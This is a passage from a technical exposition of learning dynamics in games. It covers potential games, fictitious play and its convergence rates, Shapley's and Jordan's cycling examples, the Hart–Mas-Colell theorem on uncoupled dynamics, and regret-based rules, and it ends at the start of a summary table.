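In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. For example, suppose two drivers each choose between two roads, and each driver's payoff is minus the number of cars on the chosen road. A road with one car scores 1, a road with two cars scores $1 + 2 = 3$, and the potential is minus the total score. When a driver leaves a shared road for the empty one, that driver's payoff rises from $-2$ to $-1$ and the potential rises from $-3$ to $-2$. The same construction works for any congestion game, in which the payoff from each road or other resource depends on how many players use it.

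The replicator equation behaves quite differently here. Let $P$ be the expected potential. When a player shifts probability between its actions, $P$ changes as that player's payoff does, so

$$\dot P = \sum_i \sum_a \dot x_i(a)\, u_i(a) = \sum_i \sum_a x_i(a)\,[u_i(a)-\bar u_i]\,u_i(a) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}_i,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of player $i$'s payoffs under its own mix. In matching pennies the same variance appears only as a second-order error that pushes the players outwards. Here it is the speed at which $P$ rises. The rise continues until each player's actions in use all earn the same, and because $P$ has a maximum, play cannot go round in circles. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) relies on the same shared function, whose stationary points are Nash equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that the idea carries over to stochastic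 games that have a potential in every state, where independent learners who follow their own gradients reach a Nash equilibrium.

Large steps can still prevent convergence. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) proves that the expected potential improves strictly in every round under a linear version of the rule, which multiplies each probability by one minus the step times the cost. The exponential version has no such guarantee, and large fixed steps can lead to limit cycles and chaos. For example, if the two drivers start with identical mixes and use multiplicative weights with a step of 8, both see that the road they favour is crowded and shift away from it at the same time. They settle into a cycle in which each takes the first road with probability 0.979 in one round and 0.021 in the next. The cycle lasts only if their mixes are exactly the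 same, because any difference between them grows by about a third per round.

Few games have an exact potential, but every finite game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part, once we set aside payoffs that no player can influence by its own choice. In the simplest harmonic games, the players' gains and losses from each switching alone add up to zero at every outcome. In matching pennies at Heads–Heads, for example, Row would lose 2 by switching and Column would gain 2. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, proved that optimistic and extragradient rules with small steps converge exponentially in harmonic games with any number of players, under a mild condition. This holds even when the games are not zero-sum and have many equilibria. The uncorrected rules move away from equilibrium at a geometric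 rate in harmonic games where each player's payoff is a sum over two-player games. Most games mix the two parts, and Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, point out that when the harmonic part is not zero, learning no longer amounts to climbing a fixed function.

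## Fictitious play: players who watch each other's moves

With full feedback, the players of the last section knew what each action would earn against the other's current mixed strategy. Two people with real coins see only which side the other shows. Brown's fictitious play needs no more than that. Each player knows its own payoffs, counts the other's past moves, treats the frequencies as if they were the other's mixed strategy, and plays a best reply to them. If $n_t(b)$ is the number of times the opponent has played $b$ before round $t$, player $i$ chooses

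$$a_i^t \in \arg\max_a \sum_b n_t(b)\, u_i(a,b).$$

Each player treats the observed frequencies of the others' moves as its belief about how they will play. It may start with made-up counts to represent its beliefs before the first round.

The sum in the formula is the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned so far. Multiplicative weights uses the same totals but spreads probability over all the actions. Fictitious play puts all the probability on the action with the highest total, as multiplicative weights would with an infinite step size.

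### Matching pennies by hand

Give Row the starting counts (1, 0), as if it had once seen Column show Heads, and give Column (0, 1), as if it had once seen Row show Tails. A player whose counts are tied shows Heads. In round 1 Row expects Heads and shows Heads. Column expects Tails and also shows Heads, so it loses. Its counts are now tied at (1, 1), so it shows Heads again and loses again. From round 3 it expects Heads and shows Tails. Row starts losing, but it has counted three Heads and no Tails, so it needs to see four Tails before it switches to Tails.

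| Rounds | Row shows | Column shows | Winner | Row's count of Column's Heads, Tails | Column's count of Row's Heads, Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Heads | Heads | Row | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 3–6 | Heads | Tails | Column | 3, 4 | 6, 1 |
| 7–11 | Tails | Tails | Row | 3, 9 | 6, 6 |
| 12–17 | Tails | Heads | Column | 9, 9 | 6, 12 |
| 18–24 | Heads | Heads | Row | 16, 9 | 13, 12 |
| 25–32 | Heads | Tails | Column | 16, 17 | 21, 12 |

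From round 3 on, each run is one round longer than the one before. After 20,000 rounds, the players are 104 rounds into a run of 200. Row has shown Heads 10,053 times and Column 10,047 times, so both frequencies are about 0.5025, and their exploitability is 0.01. But neither player has ever randomised, so anyone who knew the rule and the counts could have won all 20,000 rounds against either of them.

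### Games in which beliefs converge

Robinson proved that in zero-sum games, beliefs always approach the set of Nash equilibria. The following calculation explains most of the reason. Let $D$ be what Row's best fixed action would have earned so far plus what Column's best fixed action would have earned. Then $D/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, is the exploitability of the two players' action frequencies. As long as play stays in one cell of the payoff matrix, each player is using its best fixed action, so one player's best total rises by the payoff in that cell and the other's falls by the same amount. $D$ therefore stays constant, and exploitability falls as $1/t$.

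$D$ can rise only when a player switches, because the player overshoots, switching only after its old action has fallen behind. In matching pennies $D$ rises by two at every other switch and reaches 200 after 20,000 rounds. Robinson's proof, by induction on the size of the matrix, shows that the total of these overshoots grows more slowly than $t$. In continuous time there are no overshoots, so exploitability falls as $1/t$ throughout.

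Fictitious play can approach the set of equilibria without settling on one of them. Suppose Row's payoffs are 1, 0 and ¼ in the top row and 0, 1 and ¼ in the bottom row. In equilibrium, Column plays the third column and Row plays Top anywhere between a quarter and three quarters of the time. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in games of this kind Row's frequency never settles, however the players break ties. While Column plays the third column, Row's two actions earn the same, so whichever was ahead stays ahead, and Row keeps playing it until its frequency leaves the equilibrium range. Column then plays a different column for long enough to put Row's other action ahead, and Row's frequency moves back across the range. Each crossing triples the total number of rounds played.

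Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that beliefs also converge in potential games. In round $t$, each player's frequencies move about $1/t$ of the way towards its best reply. To first order, this raises the potential, evaluated at the beliefs, by $1/t$ times what the players could gain by switching to best replies. The errors are of order $1/t^2$, so their sum is finite. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite but the potential is bounded, so the possible gains can't stay above any positive level.

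Players can do badly in fictitious play even when their beliefs converge to an equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers from the last section, whose payoff is minus the number of cars on their chosen road, both start with counts of 1 for road A and ½ for road B. Each expects the other on A, so both take B. The counts become 1 and 1½, so both take A, and they keep switching together in this way. Their beliefs converge to an even split, which is a Nash equilibrium with an expected payoff of −1.5, but they share a road in every round and get −2. A driver who stuck to road A would have averaged −1.5. So fictitious play is not a no-regret rule, and the joint record of play need not approach even the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

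Proving that fictitious play converges in two-by-two games takes little further argument, as Biggar and Shames (2025) explain in *Preference graphs*. Without ties, there are only four patterns of preferences. In two of them, one player has a dominated action, and once that player's choice is fixed, the other's follows. The third is a coordination game, which has a potential. The fourth is the cycle of matching pennies, which can be rescaled into a zero-sum game. With tied payoffs, convergence can depend on the tie-breaking rule, and Moon cites two-by-two games in which a bad rule prevents it. Ulrich Berger extended the convergence result to games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number.

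### Shapley's game

With three actions each, fictitious play can fail. Shapley (1963), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave the first example. In the words of van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, one player prefers to copy the other, who prefers to play one strategy ahead. With simple payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
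| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and earn 1/3 on average. Suppose both start with action 1. Column prefers to be one ahead and moves to 2, and Row eventually follows. Column then moves to 3, Row follows, Column moves back to 1, and Row follows again. Play cycles through the six cells where one player earns 1 and never reaches the other three.

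If a tied player stays with its current action, the stages last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66 and 98 rounds. To see where the growth comes from, take a stage in which both play 1. It ends when Row's count of 1s overtakes its count of 3s, because Column is replying to Row's most frequent action. How far behind are the 1s? Two stages ago the 3s drew level with the 2s, and then Row played 3 for one more whole stage. Two stages before that, the 2s had drawn level with the 1s and then also gained a whole stage. So the 1s have two earlier stages to make up. If $T_n$ is the length of stage $n$, then apart from a few extra rounds caused by ties,

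$$T_n = T_{n-1} + T_{n-3}.$$

The lengths therefore grow by a factor of $r \approx 1.466$, which solves $r^3 = r^2 + 1$, and each lap of six stages takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before.

The averages never settle in Shapley's game because each stage, when it ends, makes up about 32 per cent of all the rounds played. Each action's frequency keeps swinging between 0.129 and 0.594 instead of approaching a third. In matching pennies, by contrast, the current run is 200 rounds out of 20,000, and that share shrinks towards zero as play continues.

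The calculation with $D$ gives a second proof. Exactly one player earns 1 in each round on the cycle, so the sum of the two leading totals grows by 1 per round, and the players' best replies to their beliefs have expected payoffs that add up to about 1. At equilibrium these payoffs would add up to two thirds, so beliefs cannot be near equilibrium while play stays on the six cells.

Some starting beliefs lead to equilibrium. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, found that random mixed starts reach it about a third of the time in one game of Shapley's class. This convergence isn't very reassuring, at least in the version above. Suppose Row starts with the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Column with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Row then plays 1, 3, 2 while Column plays 3, 2, 1, and both repeat these moves forever. Both beliefs converge to an even mix,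 but neither player ever earns anything. The pattern depends on both players switching in the same round every time, which would have probability zero in continuous time.

### Which cycles are stable

Shapley defined his game by the order of each player's preferences, without fixing the payoff values. Biggar and Shames draw this order as a preference graph. Its nodes are the cells of the payoff matrix, and an arrow runs from one cell to another if one player can gain by making that change alone. In Shapley's game, the arrows form a loop through six cells, and the other three cells have arrows only into the loop. A sink equilibrium is a set of cells that no arrow leaves and in which every cell can be reached from every other. In a game without ties, a pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one cell, and the loop in Shapley's game is a sink equilibrium with six.

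In the continuous form of fictitious play, the averages can still converge when play follows a loop of four cells, as in matching pennies. But Krishna and Sjöström proved in 1998 that the averages don't converge if a two-player game has a fully mixed equilibrium and play follows a longer loop from a whole region of starting points. Shapley's graph is the smallest two-player graph with neither a one-cell sink nor a loop of four.

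Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, found a test for whether play will keep following a given loop. They record the total payoff $w$ that each action of each player would have earned so far. While play stays in a cell $p$, these totals grow at constant rates $u(p)$. The time until the next switch is the gap between the leading action and its challenger, divided by the speed at which the gap closes, and so is a linear function $c^\top w$ of the totals. The totals at the switch are therefore

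$$w' = w + u(p)\,c^\top w = (I + u(p)\,c^\top)\,w,$$

which is a fixed matrix times the old totals. Multiplying the matrices for all the steps of the loop gives a single matrix for a whole lap. The loop is stable if this matrix has one eigenvalue that is larger in size than all the others, and the corresponding totals lead play round the loop in the right order and with a positive time in every cell. Play then follows the loop from a whole region of starting points, and all of them lead to the same long-run pattern. In Shapley's game the eigenvalue is the 9.9 by which a lap grows. For a loop of four it is 1, so laps don't grow in continuous time.

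The test takes polynomial time for a given loop, and a loop passes it exactly when it is also stable under the replicator equation. Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that a loop that is a sink equilibrium passes whatever the payoffs. It is still unknown how hard it is to find a stable loop in a large game, or to tell whether one exists.

Their other main example is a game that James Jordan published in 1993. Three players sit in a circle, each shows Heads or Tails, and each wants to differ from the player on its left. If differing earns 1, each player earns ½ in the only equilibrium, for a total of 1.5. The sink is a loop through the six cells where the players don't all show the same side. In each of these cells exactly two players differ from their left-hand neighbour, so the total is 2. The gap is far bigger if differing earns 10 for a player who shows Tails and still 1 for a player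 who shows Heads. In equilibrium each player then shows Heads with probability 1/11 and earns 10/11, for a total of 2.73. On the loop one player always earns 10 and another earns 1, for a total of 11. Biggar and Papadimitriou credit Robert Kleinberg and colleagues (2011) with proving that the loop's advantage has no upper limit.

In Shapley's game, too, both players earn more when play fails to converge. Each player's average payoff swings between 0.41 and 0.59 in the long run, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium.

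Larger sinks are less reliable guides than loops. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) built a three-player game in which play that starts arbitrarily close to a sink equilibrium drifts away from it. They studied a family of continuous-time no-regret rules that includes the replicator equation. The preference graph records who gains from each change but not how much, and in this game the amounts matter. They also proved that any set of strategies that attracts all nearby play must contain every cell that can be reached from its own cells through profitable changes by one player at a time.

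Fictitious play can also get caught in a loop that is not a sink. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* constructs a game in which each player has nine actions and a path of best replies leads from every cell to a pure equilibrium. But from some starting points, fictitious play cycles through the same 18 cells forever. Players who gradually forget old moves and make small random errors do learn to coordinate in the long run. Van Strien and Sparrow found chaos in a family of games that generalises Shapley's.

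### Randomised best replies

In smooth fictitious play, which Fudenberg and Kreps introduced in 1993, players apply the quantal response formula to their beliefs instead of choosing the best reply. In the matching pennies run, Row's belief after 20,000 rounds makes Heads worth about 0.01 more than Tails. Given that belief, an ordinary fictitious player is certain to show Heads, while a smooth one with an exploration temperature of 0.1 shows Heads about 52 per cent of the time. Under the smooth rule, small changes in belief cause small changes in behaviour, so if the beliefs converge, the strategies do too. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that both converge in zero-sum and potential games, among others. The limit is a quantal response equilibrium.

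Randomising also protects a player against opponents who try to predict its moves. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1995 that a smooth player's regret per round stays small against any opponent if the temperature is low.

It can stop the cycling in Shapley's game, but only if there is enough of it. Near equilibrium, a small shift in one player's frequencies changes the other's choice probabilities by $1/(3\tau)$ times as much, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The way the game rotates turns half of that into an outward push. Old rounds still weigh on the average and pull it back, and a small displacement from equilibrium ends up changing in proportion to

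$$t^{\,\frac{1}{6\tau} - 1}.$$

In Shapley's game, the displacement dies out if the temperature is above one sixth and grows if it is lower. In matching pennies, the push has no outward part, so the displacement shrinks as $1/t$ at any temperature, apart from random noise. A modest amount of randomness is therefore enough for convergence in matching pennies, but in Shapley's game the players need to ignore much of what they know about their own payoffs.

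Smooth players can also manage without knowing their own payoff functions. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games*, studied players who see each other's moves and estimate their payoffs from the rewards they receive. In their games each player's payoff is a sum over its interactions with each of the others, and depends on what the others do but not on who does it. Players therefore only need to record how many of the others chose each action. With five players and three actions, each player has 45 rewards to estimate instead of 243. This rule comes close to a Nash equilibrium under the same conditions as ordinary fictitious play. In simulations, players using it learned faster than players who tracked each of the others separately, and faster than players who didn't watch the others at all.

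### How fast beliefs converge

Robinson's proof gives a very weak guarantee. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, it implies that the exploitability of the frequencies falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten actions each, this bound is $t^{-1/18}$, which, ignoring constants, takes $10^{18}$ rounds to reach 0.1. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game. Matching pennies fits this conjecture, since $D$ is about $\sqrt{2t}$ after $t$ rounds.

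Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture after 55 years, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). They considered the game in which Row earns 1 if both players choose the same one of $n$ actions, and 0 otherwise, and found a way of breaking ties that slows fictitious play to a rate of $t^{-1/n}$. Their tie-breaking changes from round to round and works against convergence, and no actual player would have reason to break ties this way. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game if players break ties by a fixed order of preference. These results left open a weaker version of the conjecture, for games with a fixed tie-breaking rule or with no ties.

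Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted this version with a game of ten actions each in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In a single copy, the leading total grows as the square root of the number of rounds, because the runs keep getting longer. In the full game, play moves from one copy to the next, and the payoffs between copies undo enough of the progress that each visit raises the leading total as if play had just started. The $k$th visit lasts about $k^2$ rounds and adds about $k$ to the total. After $k$ visits, $t \approx k^3$ rounds have passed and the leading total is about $k^2$, so exploitability is about $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

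In November 2026 Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no single power of $t$ bounds the convergence rate for all zero-sum games. For every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which exploitability falls as $t^{-1/k}$. The players start with the same prescribed action, and from then on each has exactly one best reply in every round. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and builds each game from the previous one by adding actions that repeatedly reset the relative scores, so that play goes through long stretches of the smaller game again. With 20 actions the rate is $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 then takes $10^8$ rounds, compared with 10,000 at Karlin's rate. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT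 and Gemini, and checked the proof with the proof checker Lean.

Fictitious play is slow because it jumps to the leading action however small the lead, not because its players lack information. With the same observations, a no-regret rule such as multiplicative weights guarantees that average strategies converge at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) keep the jumps but change how much weight each new move gets in the average. In each round they choose the weight that minimizes exploitability, subject to a small minimum weight, and recover a rate of $1/t$ with a constant that depends on the game. But the weight depends on both players' payoffs, so a player who uses the method has to know that the game is zero-sum.

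It isn't known which games obey Karlin's rate, though generalised rock-paper-scissors does if both players start the same way and break ties the same way. It also isn't known whether games with $n$ actions can be as slow as about $t^{-1/n}$ under a fixed tie-breaking rule, but the new games reach only about $t^{-1/\sqrt{n}}$. In potential games, beliefs always converge, but in the worst case this can take exponentially many rounds in the size of the game.

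## A three-player game that defeats players who do not know each other's payoffs

In Jordan's game, where each of three players in a circle wants to differ from the player on its left, continuous fictitious play follows a loop of six cells instead of reaching the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that when players don't know each other's payoffs, no single smooth, memoryless rule brings them to equilibrium at an exponential rate in Jordan's game and every game close to it. The proof doesn't assume that players try to raise their own payoffs or behave sensibly in any other way.

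### Each player's equilibrium strategy depends on another's payoff

Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns 0 if it matches the player it wants to differ from. If it differs, it earns 1 for showing Tails and $a_i$ for showing Heads, where $a_i$ is close to 1. Jordan's game is the case where all three $a_i$ are exactly 1.

Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ shows Heads. Player 1 expects $a_1(1-x_2)$ from Heads and $x_2$ from Tails. Three players in a circle can't all differ from their neighbours, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. It follows that every player must randomise, which a player will do only if both of its actions earn the same. For player 1 that means $x_2 = a_1/(1+a_1)$. The same reasoning for the other two gives the only equilibrium:

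$$x_1^* = \frac{a_3}{1+a_3}, \qquad x_2^* = \frac{a_1}{1+a_1}, \qquad x_3^* = \frac{a_2}{1+a_2}.$$

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends only on $a_3$, a number in player 3's payoff function. If $a_3$ rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1 shows Heads 52.4 per cent of the time in equilibrium instead of 50, although its own payoffs have not changed.

### Why the equilibrium cannot attract

Hart and Mas-Colell give the players a lot of information. Each sees the others' current mixed strategies and knows its own payoff function $u_i$. Its strategy moves at a speed

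$$\dot x_i = F_i(x_1, x_2, x_3;\, u_i).$$

$F_i$ leaves out only the other players' payoff functions. If players could use those too, the task would be trivial, because each could compute the equilibrium and move directly toward it.

Suppose that such a rule reaches the equilibrium in every game of the family. Players who are already at equilibrium must then stay there. The game with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $a_3 = y/(1-y)$ has its equilibrium at $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so player 1 must stay at $y$ when the other two are at one half. Player 1 has the same payoff function in this game as in Jordan's game, so it moves the same way in both. In Jordan's game, then, player 1 also stays where it is whenever the other two are at one half. If something nudges it from 0.50 to 0.52, it stays at 0.52, because it can't tell Jordan's game from the game whose equilibrium has player 1 at 0.52.

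The effect on stability appears in the Jacobian, the matrix that turns small displacements from equilibrium into speeds. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in player $i$'s speed per unit of displacement of player $j$. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of displacement grow, so a pattern dies out exponentially if its eigenvalue has a negative real part. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which measure how each player reacts to its own displacement. The argument above makes all three diagonal entries zero, so the real parts of the eigenvalues add up to zero and can't all be negative.

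The structure of the game determines more of the matrix. Changing $a_2$ as well moves player 3's equilibrium strategy without affecting player 1's payoffs, so player 1 must also ignore small displacements of player 3. It can react only to player 2, and the Jacobian has the form

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are the three cube roots of $cde$. If $cde$ isn't zero, the roots lie 120 degrees apart around a circle, and at least one of them has a positive real part. Some small displacements from the equilibrium therefore grow, and play moves away from it.

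Let $d_i = x_i - \tfrac12$ be player $i$'s displacement from equilibrium in Jordan's game. Under gradient ascent, for example, with a suitable unit of time, $\dot d_1 = -d_2$, $\dot d_2 = -d_3$ and $\dot d_3 = -d_1$. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) give the eigenvalues as $-1$ and $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$ in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, which extends the theorem to players whose strategies are quantum states. If all three players are displaced by the same amount, they return to equilibrium. Almost any other displacement spirals outwards and doubles about every 1.4 units of time.

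### When every eigenvalue has zero real part

If $c$, $d$ or $e$ is zero, all three eigenvalues are zero and the Jacobian no longer determines whether nearby paths converge. The Jacobian is also inconclusive in matching pennies, where the replicator equation has two imaginary eigenvalues and the players circle forever. Hart and Mas-Colell exclude such cases by assuming that all eigenvalues have strictly negative real parts, so the equilibrium attracts nearby paths exponentially fast.

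This assumption matters, as a made-up rule shows. Let player 1 move at the speed

$$\dot d_1 = -d_2^2\,(2d_1 + d_2),$$

and let the other two do the same with their own neighbours. Player 1 stands still whenever player 2 is at one half, as the proof requires. Yet in Jordan's game play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point. If player 1 is the furthest from one half, then $2d_1 + d_2$ has the same sign as $d_1$, so player 1 moves back towards one half or stands still, and it can't stand still for long. Convergence is slow, with the distance shrinking like $1/\sqrt t$.

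The rule fails once the game changes. Suppose $a_3$ is raised a little, and each player measures its neighbour's displacement from the point at which the player itself is indifferent. Player 1's equilibrium probability is then above one half, so near the equilibrium $2d_1 + d_2$ is always positive and player 1's probability of Heads can only fall. If it starts slightly below its equilibrium value, it moves further away. The theorem does not rule out that some subtler slow rule could work for every game in the family.

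The proof also requires a family of games in which one player's payoffs can change while the others' stay the same. This can't happen among zero-sum games, because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the other's. Rules that converge in every zero-sum game therefore don't contradict the theorem. Two players are enough for the theorem if they have a continuum of actions. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, each player picks a point in a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction as the other but twice as far out.

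Finally, the players have no memory, no clock and no randomness. How each player's position changes depends only on all the players' current positions, though a position can be the average of a player's past moves, as in fictitious play. Most ways around the theorem drop one of these restrictions.

### Remembering two rounds

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, moved to play in rounds and let the players randomise. Each player knows its own payoff function and sees everyone's moves. Randomness alone isn't enough if the players remember only the last round, even in games with a pure equilibrium. Their example adds a third action to matching pennies:

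| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (3, 3). In every other cell exactly one player is already playing a best reply. That player must repeat its action because, as in the three-player game, the other player's payoffs could make the current cell the only equilibrium, and then moving would be a mistake. So only one player can move at a time, and play can reach (3, 3) only from a cell where one player already plays 3. But every action is a best reply to 3, so in such a cell the other player stays put. Play that starts outside (3, 3) therefore never reaches it.

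When players remember the last two rounds, a simple rule leads them to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. If every player repeated their own action in those two rounds, a player whose action was a best reply plays it again. Otherwise, the player picks an action at random. Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they repeat it forever. After any other pair of rounds, at least one player randomises, so sooner or later they play an equilibrium twice in a row by chance. Players use the repetition as a signal to test their own actions against the others'.

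The drawback is that the rule is slow, taking about 103 rounds on average in the game above. With ten players who have two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, random play has to land on that equilibrium, one cell out of 1,024, twice in a row, which takes roughly a million rounds.

Hart and Mas-Colell show that remembering one round is enough for convergence in two-player games, provided there are no ties. It is not enough with three players, and their counterexample is Jordan's game with a third action.

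### Recall and memory in games without pure equilibria

The same search can find approximate mixed equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. The players look at blocks of $K$ rounds instead of single rounds. They randomise until the last two blocks are identical and each player finds that its action frequencies in the block are a near-best reply to the others'. Then they repeat the block forever. With two players, two actions each and blocks of ten rounds, the chance that random play repeats the last block is $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million.

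The frequencies of each player's moves settle, but the moves are synchronised, and anyone who knew the block could predict every one. A more elaborate version uses random delays to break the synchronisation, so that the joint record of play also looks like an equilibrium. But a rule that uses only the last $R$ rounds cannot guarantee that a player's strategy itself settles on the equilibrium mix. If both players' current strategies in matching pennies did settle close to one half, every sequence of moves would eventually occur, including $R$ rounds of Heads–Heads, and Row would still play Heads about half the time after them. If Row's payoffs stay the same but Column always prefers Heads, the only equilibrium is Heads–Heads, so after the same $R$ rounds Row should play Heads almost every time. Row has the same payoffs and the same recent history in both games, so no such rule can make it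 do both.

The problem disappears if the players have a finite memory that they control, instead of a window that always shows the latest rounds. Once the test succeeds, each player can store the frequencies it found, stop updating its memory, and play those frequencies as a mixed strategy from then on. Both kinds of player can store the same amount of data, but only players who control their memory can choose to keep an old observation.

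Hart and Mas-Colell require rules to be stationary. If players could act on the round number, they might spend the first few thousand rounds communicating their payoff functions through their moves. The rule would still formally be uncoupled, but the players would then know each other's payoffs.

### Testing one's own regret

Regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed in 2006, also searches at random but doesn't need an exact repetition. Each player picks a mixed strategy at random, plays it for many rounds, and then computes its regret over those rounds. If the regret exceeds a tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random, and otherwise it keeps the old one. In matching pennies with a tolerance of 0.1, two randomly drawn strategies both pass the test about one time in a hundred.

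Talebi describes a version by Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi in which players who pass the test still redraw now and then. This lets them escape bad situations in games with more than two players. Germano and Lugosi also shrink the tolerance over time in a controlled way, and in games without ties the current strategies then converge to an exact Nash equilibrium. Convergence is again slow, as the number of rounds needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-C}$, with $C$ proportional to the total number of actions in the game.

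Regret testing also works for players who see only their own payoffs. In a few randomly chosen rounds of each stretch, a player tries each of its actions and compares that action's average reward with what its chosen strategy earned. This comparison is possible because the other players keep their strategies fixed during the stretch. However, any strategy changes must happen at the same time for all players, and Talebi doubts that the version with a shrinking tolerance would still work if their clocks were not synchronized.

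### Regret matching and correlated equilibrium

Players have a much easier task if they only need to reach correlated equilibrium. The regret matching procedure that Hart and Mas-Colell proposed in 2000 uses internal regret, while the version in poker programs compares a player's record with single fixed actions. In the 2000 procedure, a player who has just used action $j$ calculates, for each other action $k$, how much more it would have earned per round if it had used $k$ every time it used $j$. It then switches to $k$ with a probability proportional to that amount, and otherwise repeats $j$.

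Suppose Row has played Heads in 60 of 100 rounds of matching pennies, and Column played Heads in 20 of those 60 and Tails in 40. Row lost a net 20 in those rounds and would have won a net 20 with Tails, so Row's regret is 40, or 0.4 per round over all 100 rounds. If the probability of switching is one quarter of the regret per round, Row switches to Tails with probability 0.1 after a round of Heads.

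If everyone follows this rule, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. In Jordan's game, the set includes the uniform distribution over the six cells of the loop. A player told to show Heads knows that its neighbour shows Tails with probability two thirds, so obeying is its best choice.

However, the rule guarantees less than regret testing does. The record approaches a set but need not settle on one point in it, and current behaviour can stay erratic. In simulations of matching pennies that Talebi reproduces, the long-run frequencies settle while the frequencies over short windows keep changing. A payoff-only version of the rule has the same guarantee. It uses the rounds in which the player chose action $k$ to estimate what $k$ would have earned, with weights that correct for how often the player chose it.

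Uncoupled players can reach correlated equilibrium but not Nash equilibrium, even though only the former involves a mediator. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that coordination has to enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule. In regret matching, the shared history of play replaces the mediator.

### Trial and error with only one's own rewards

Young's trial-and-error learning (2009) is a payoff-only rule for games with pure equilibria. Each player has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods.

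A content player repeats its benchmark action but experiments with another with a small probability $\epsilon$. If an experiment gives a higher payoff than the benchmark, the new action and payoff become the benchmark. If the player's payoff changes when it didn't experiment, another player must have changed its action. The player becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall, and repeats its action to see whether the change lasts. If a rise lasts, the higher payoff becomes the new benchmark payoff. If a fall lasts, the player becomes discontent and picks actions at random until it accepts one. It is more likely to accept an action when the payoff is higher and the old benchmark payoff is lower.

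In the two-driver game from earlier sections, each driver's payoff is minus the number of cars on their road. Suppose both are content on road A, earning −2. One of them tries road B, earns −1 and adopts it. The other also earns −1 without changing roads, becomes hopeful, earns −1 again and raises its benchmark, and the two are now at an equilibrium. If the first driver later tries road A again, both earn −2 for one round. The first then returns to B, and the second is watchful for a round before becoming content again, so a single experiment doesn't upset the equilibrium.

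Young proved that play is at a pure equilibrium at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the time if the game has one, experiments are rare enough, and every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it. Under this last condition, when one player becomes discontent and starts to search, others notice the effect on their payoffs and start searching too. The result holds without this condition in two-player games.

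How discontent players choose what to accept affects which equilibrium they reach. Talebi ran the rule in a game with two pure equilibria, one with a payoff of 2 for each player and the other with payoffs of 1 and 4. The players spent between 12.5 and 72 per cent of the time at the equilibrium with equal payoffs, depending on the acceptance formula.

### What the players' information allows

Yakov Babichenko worked out the limits of payoff-only learning in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012). The table combines his results, as Talebi summarises them, with those of Hart and Mas-Colell. All the uncoupled rules for Nash equilibrium in the table are stationary.

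| Goal | Uncoupled rules | Payoff-only rules |
|---|---|---|
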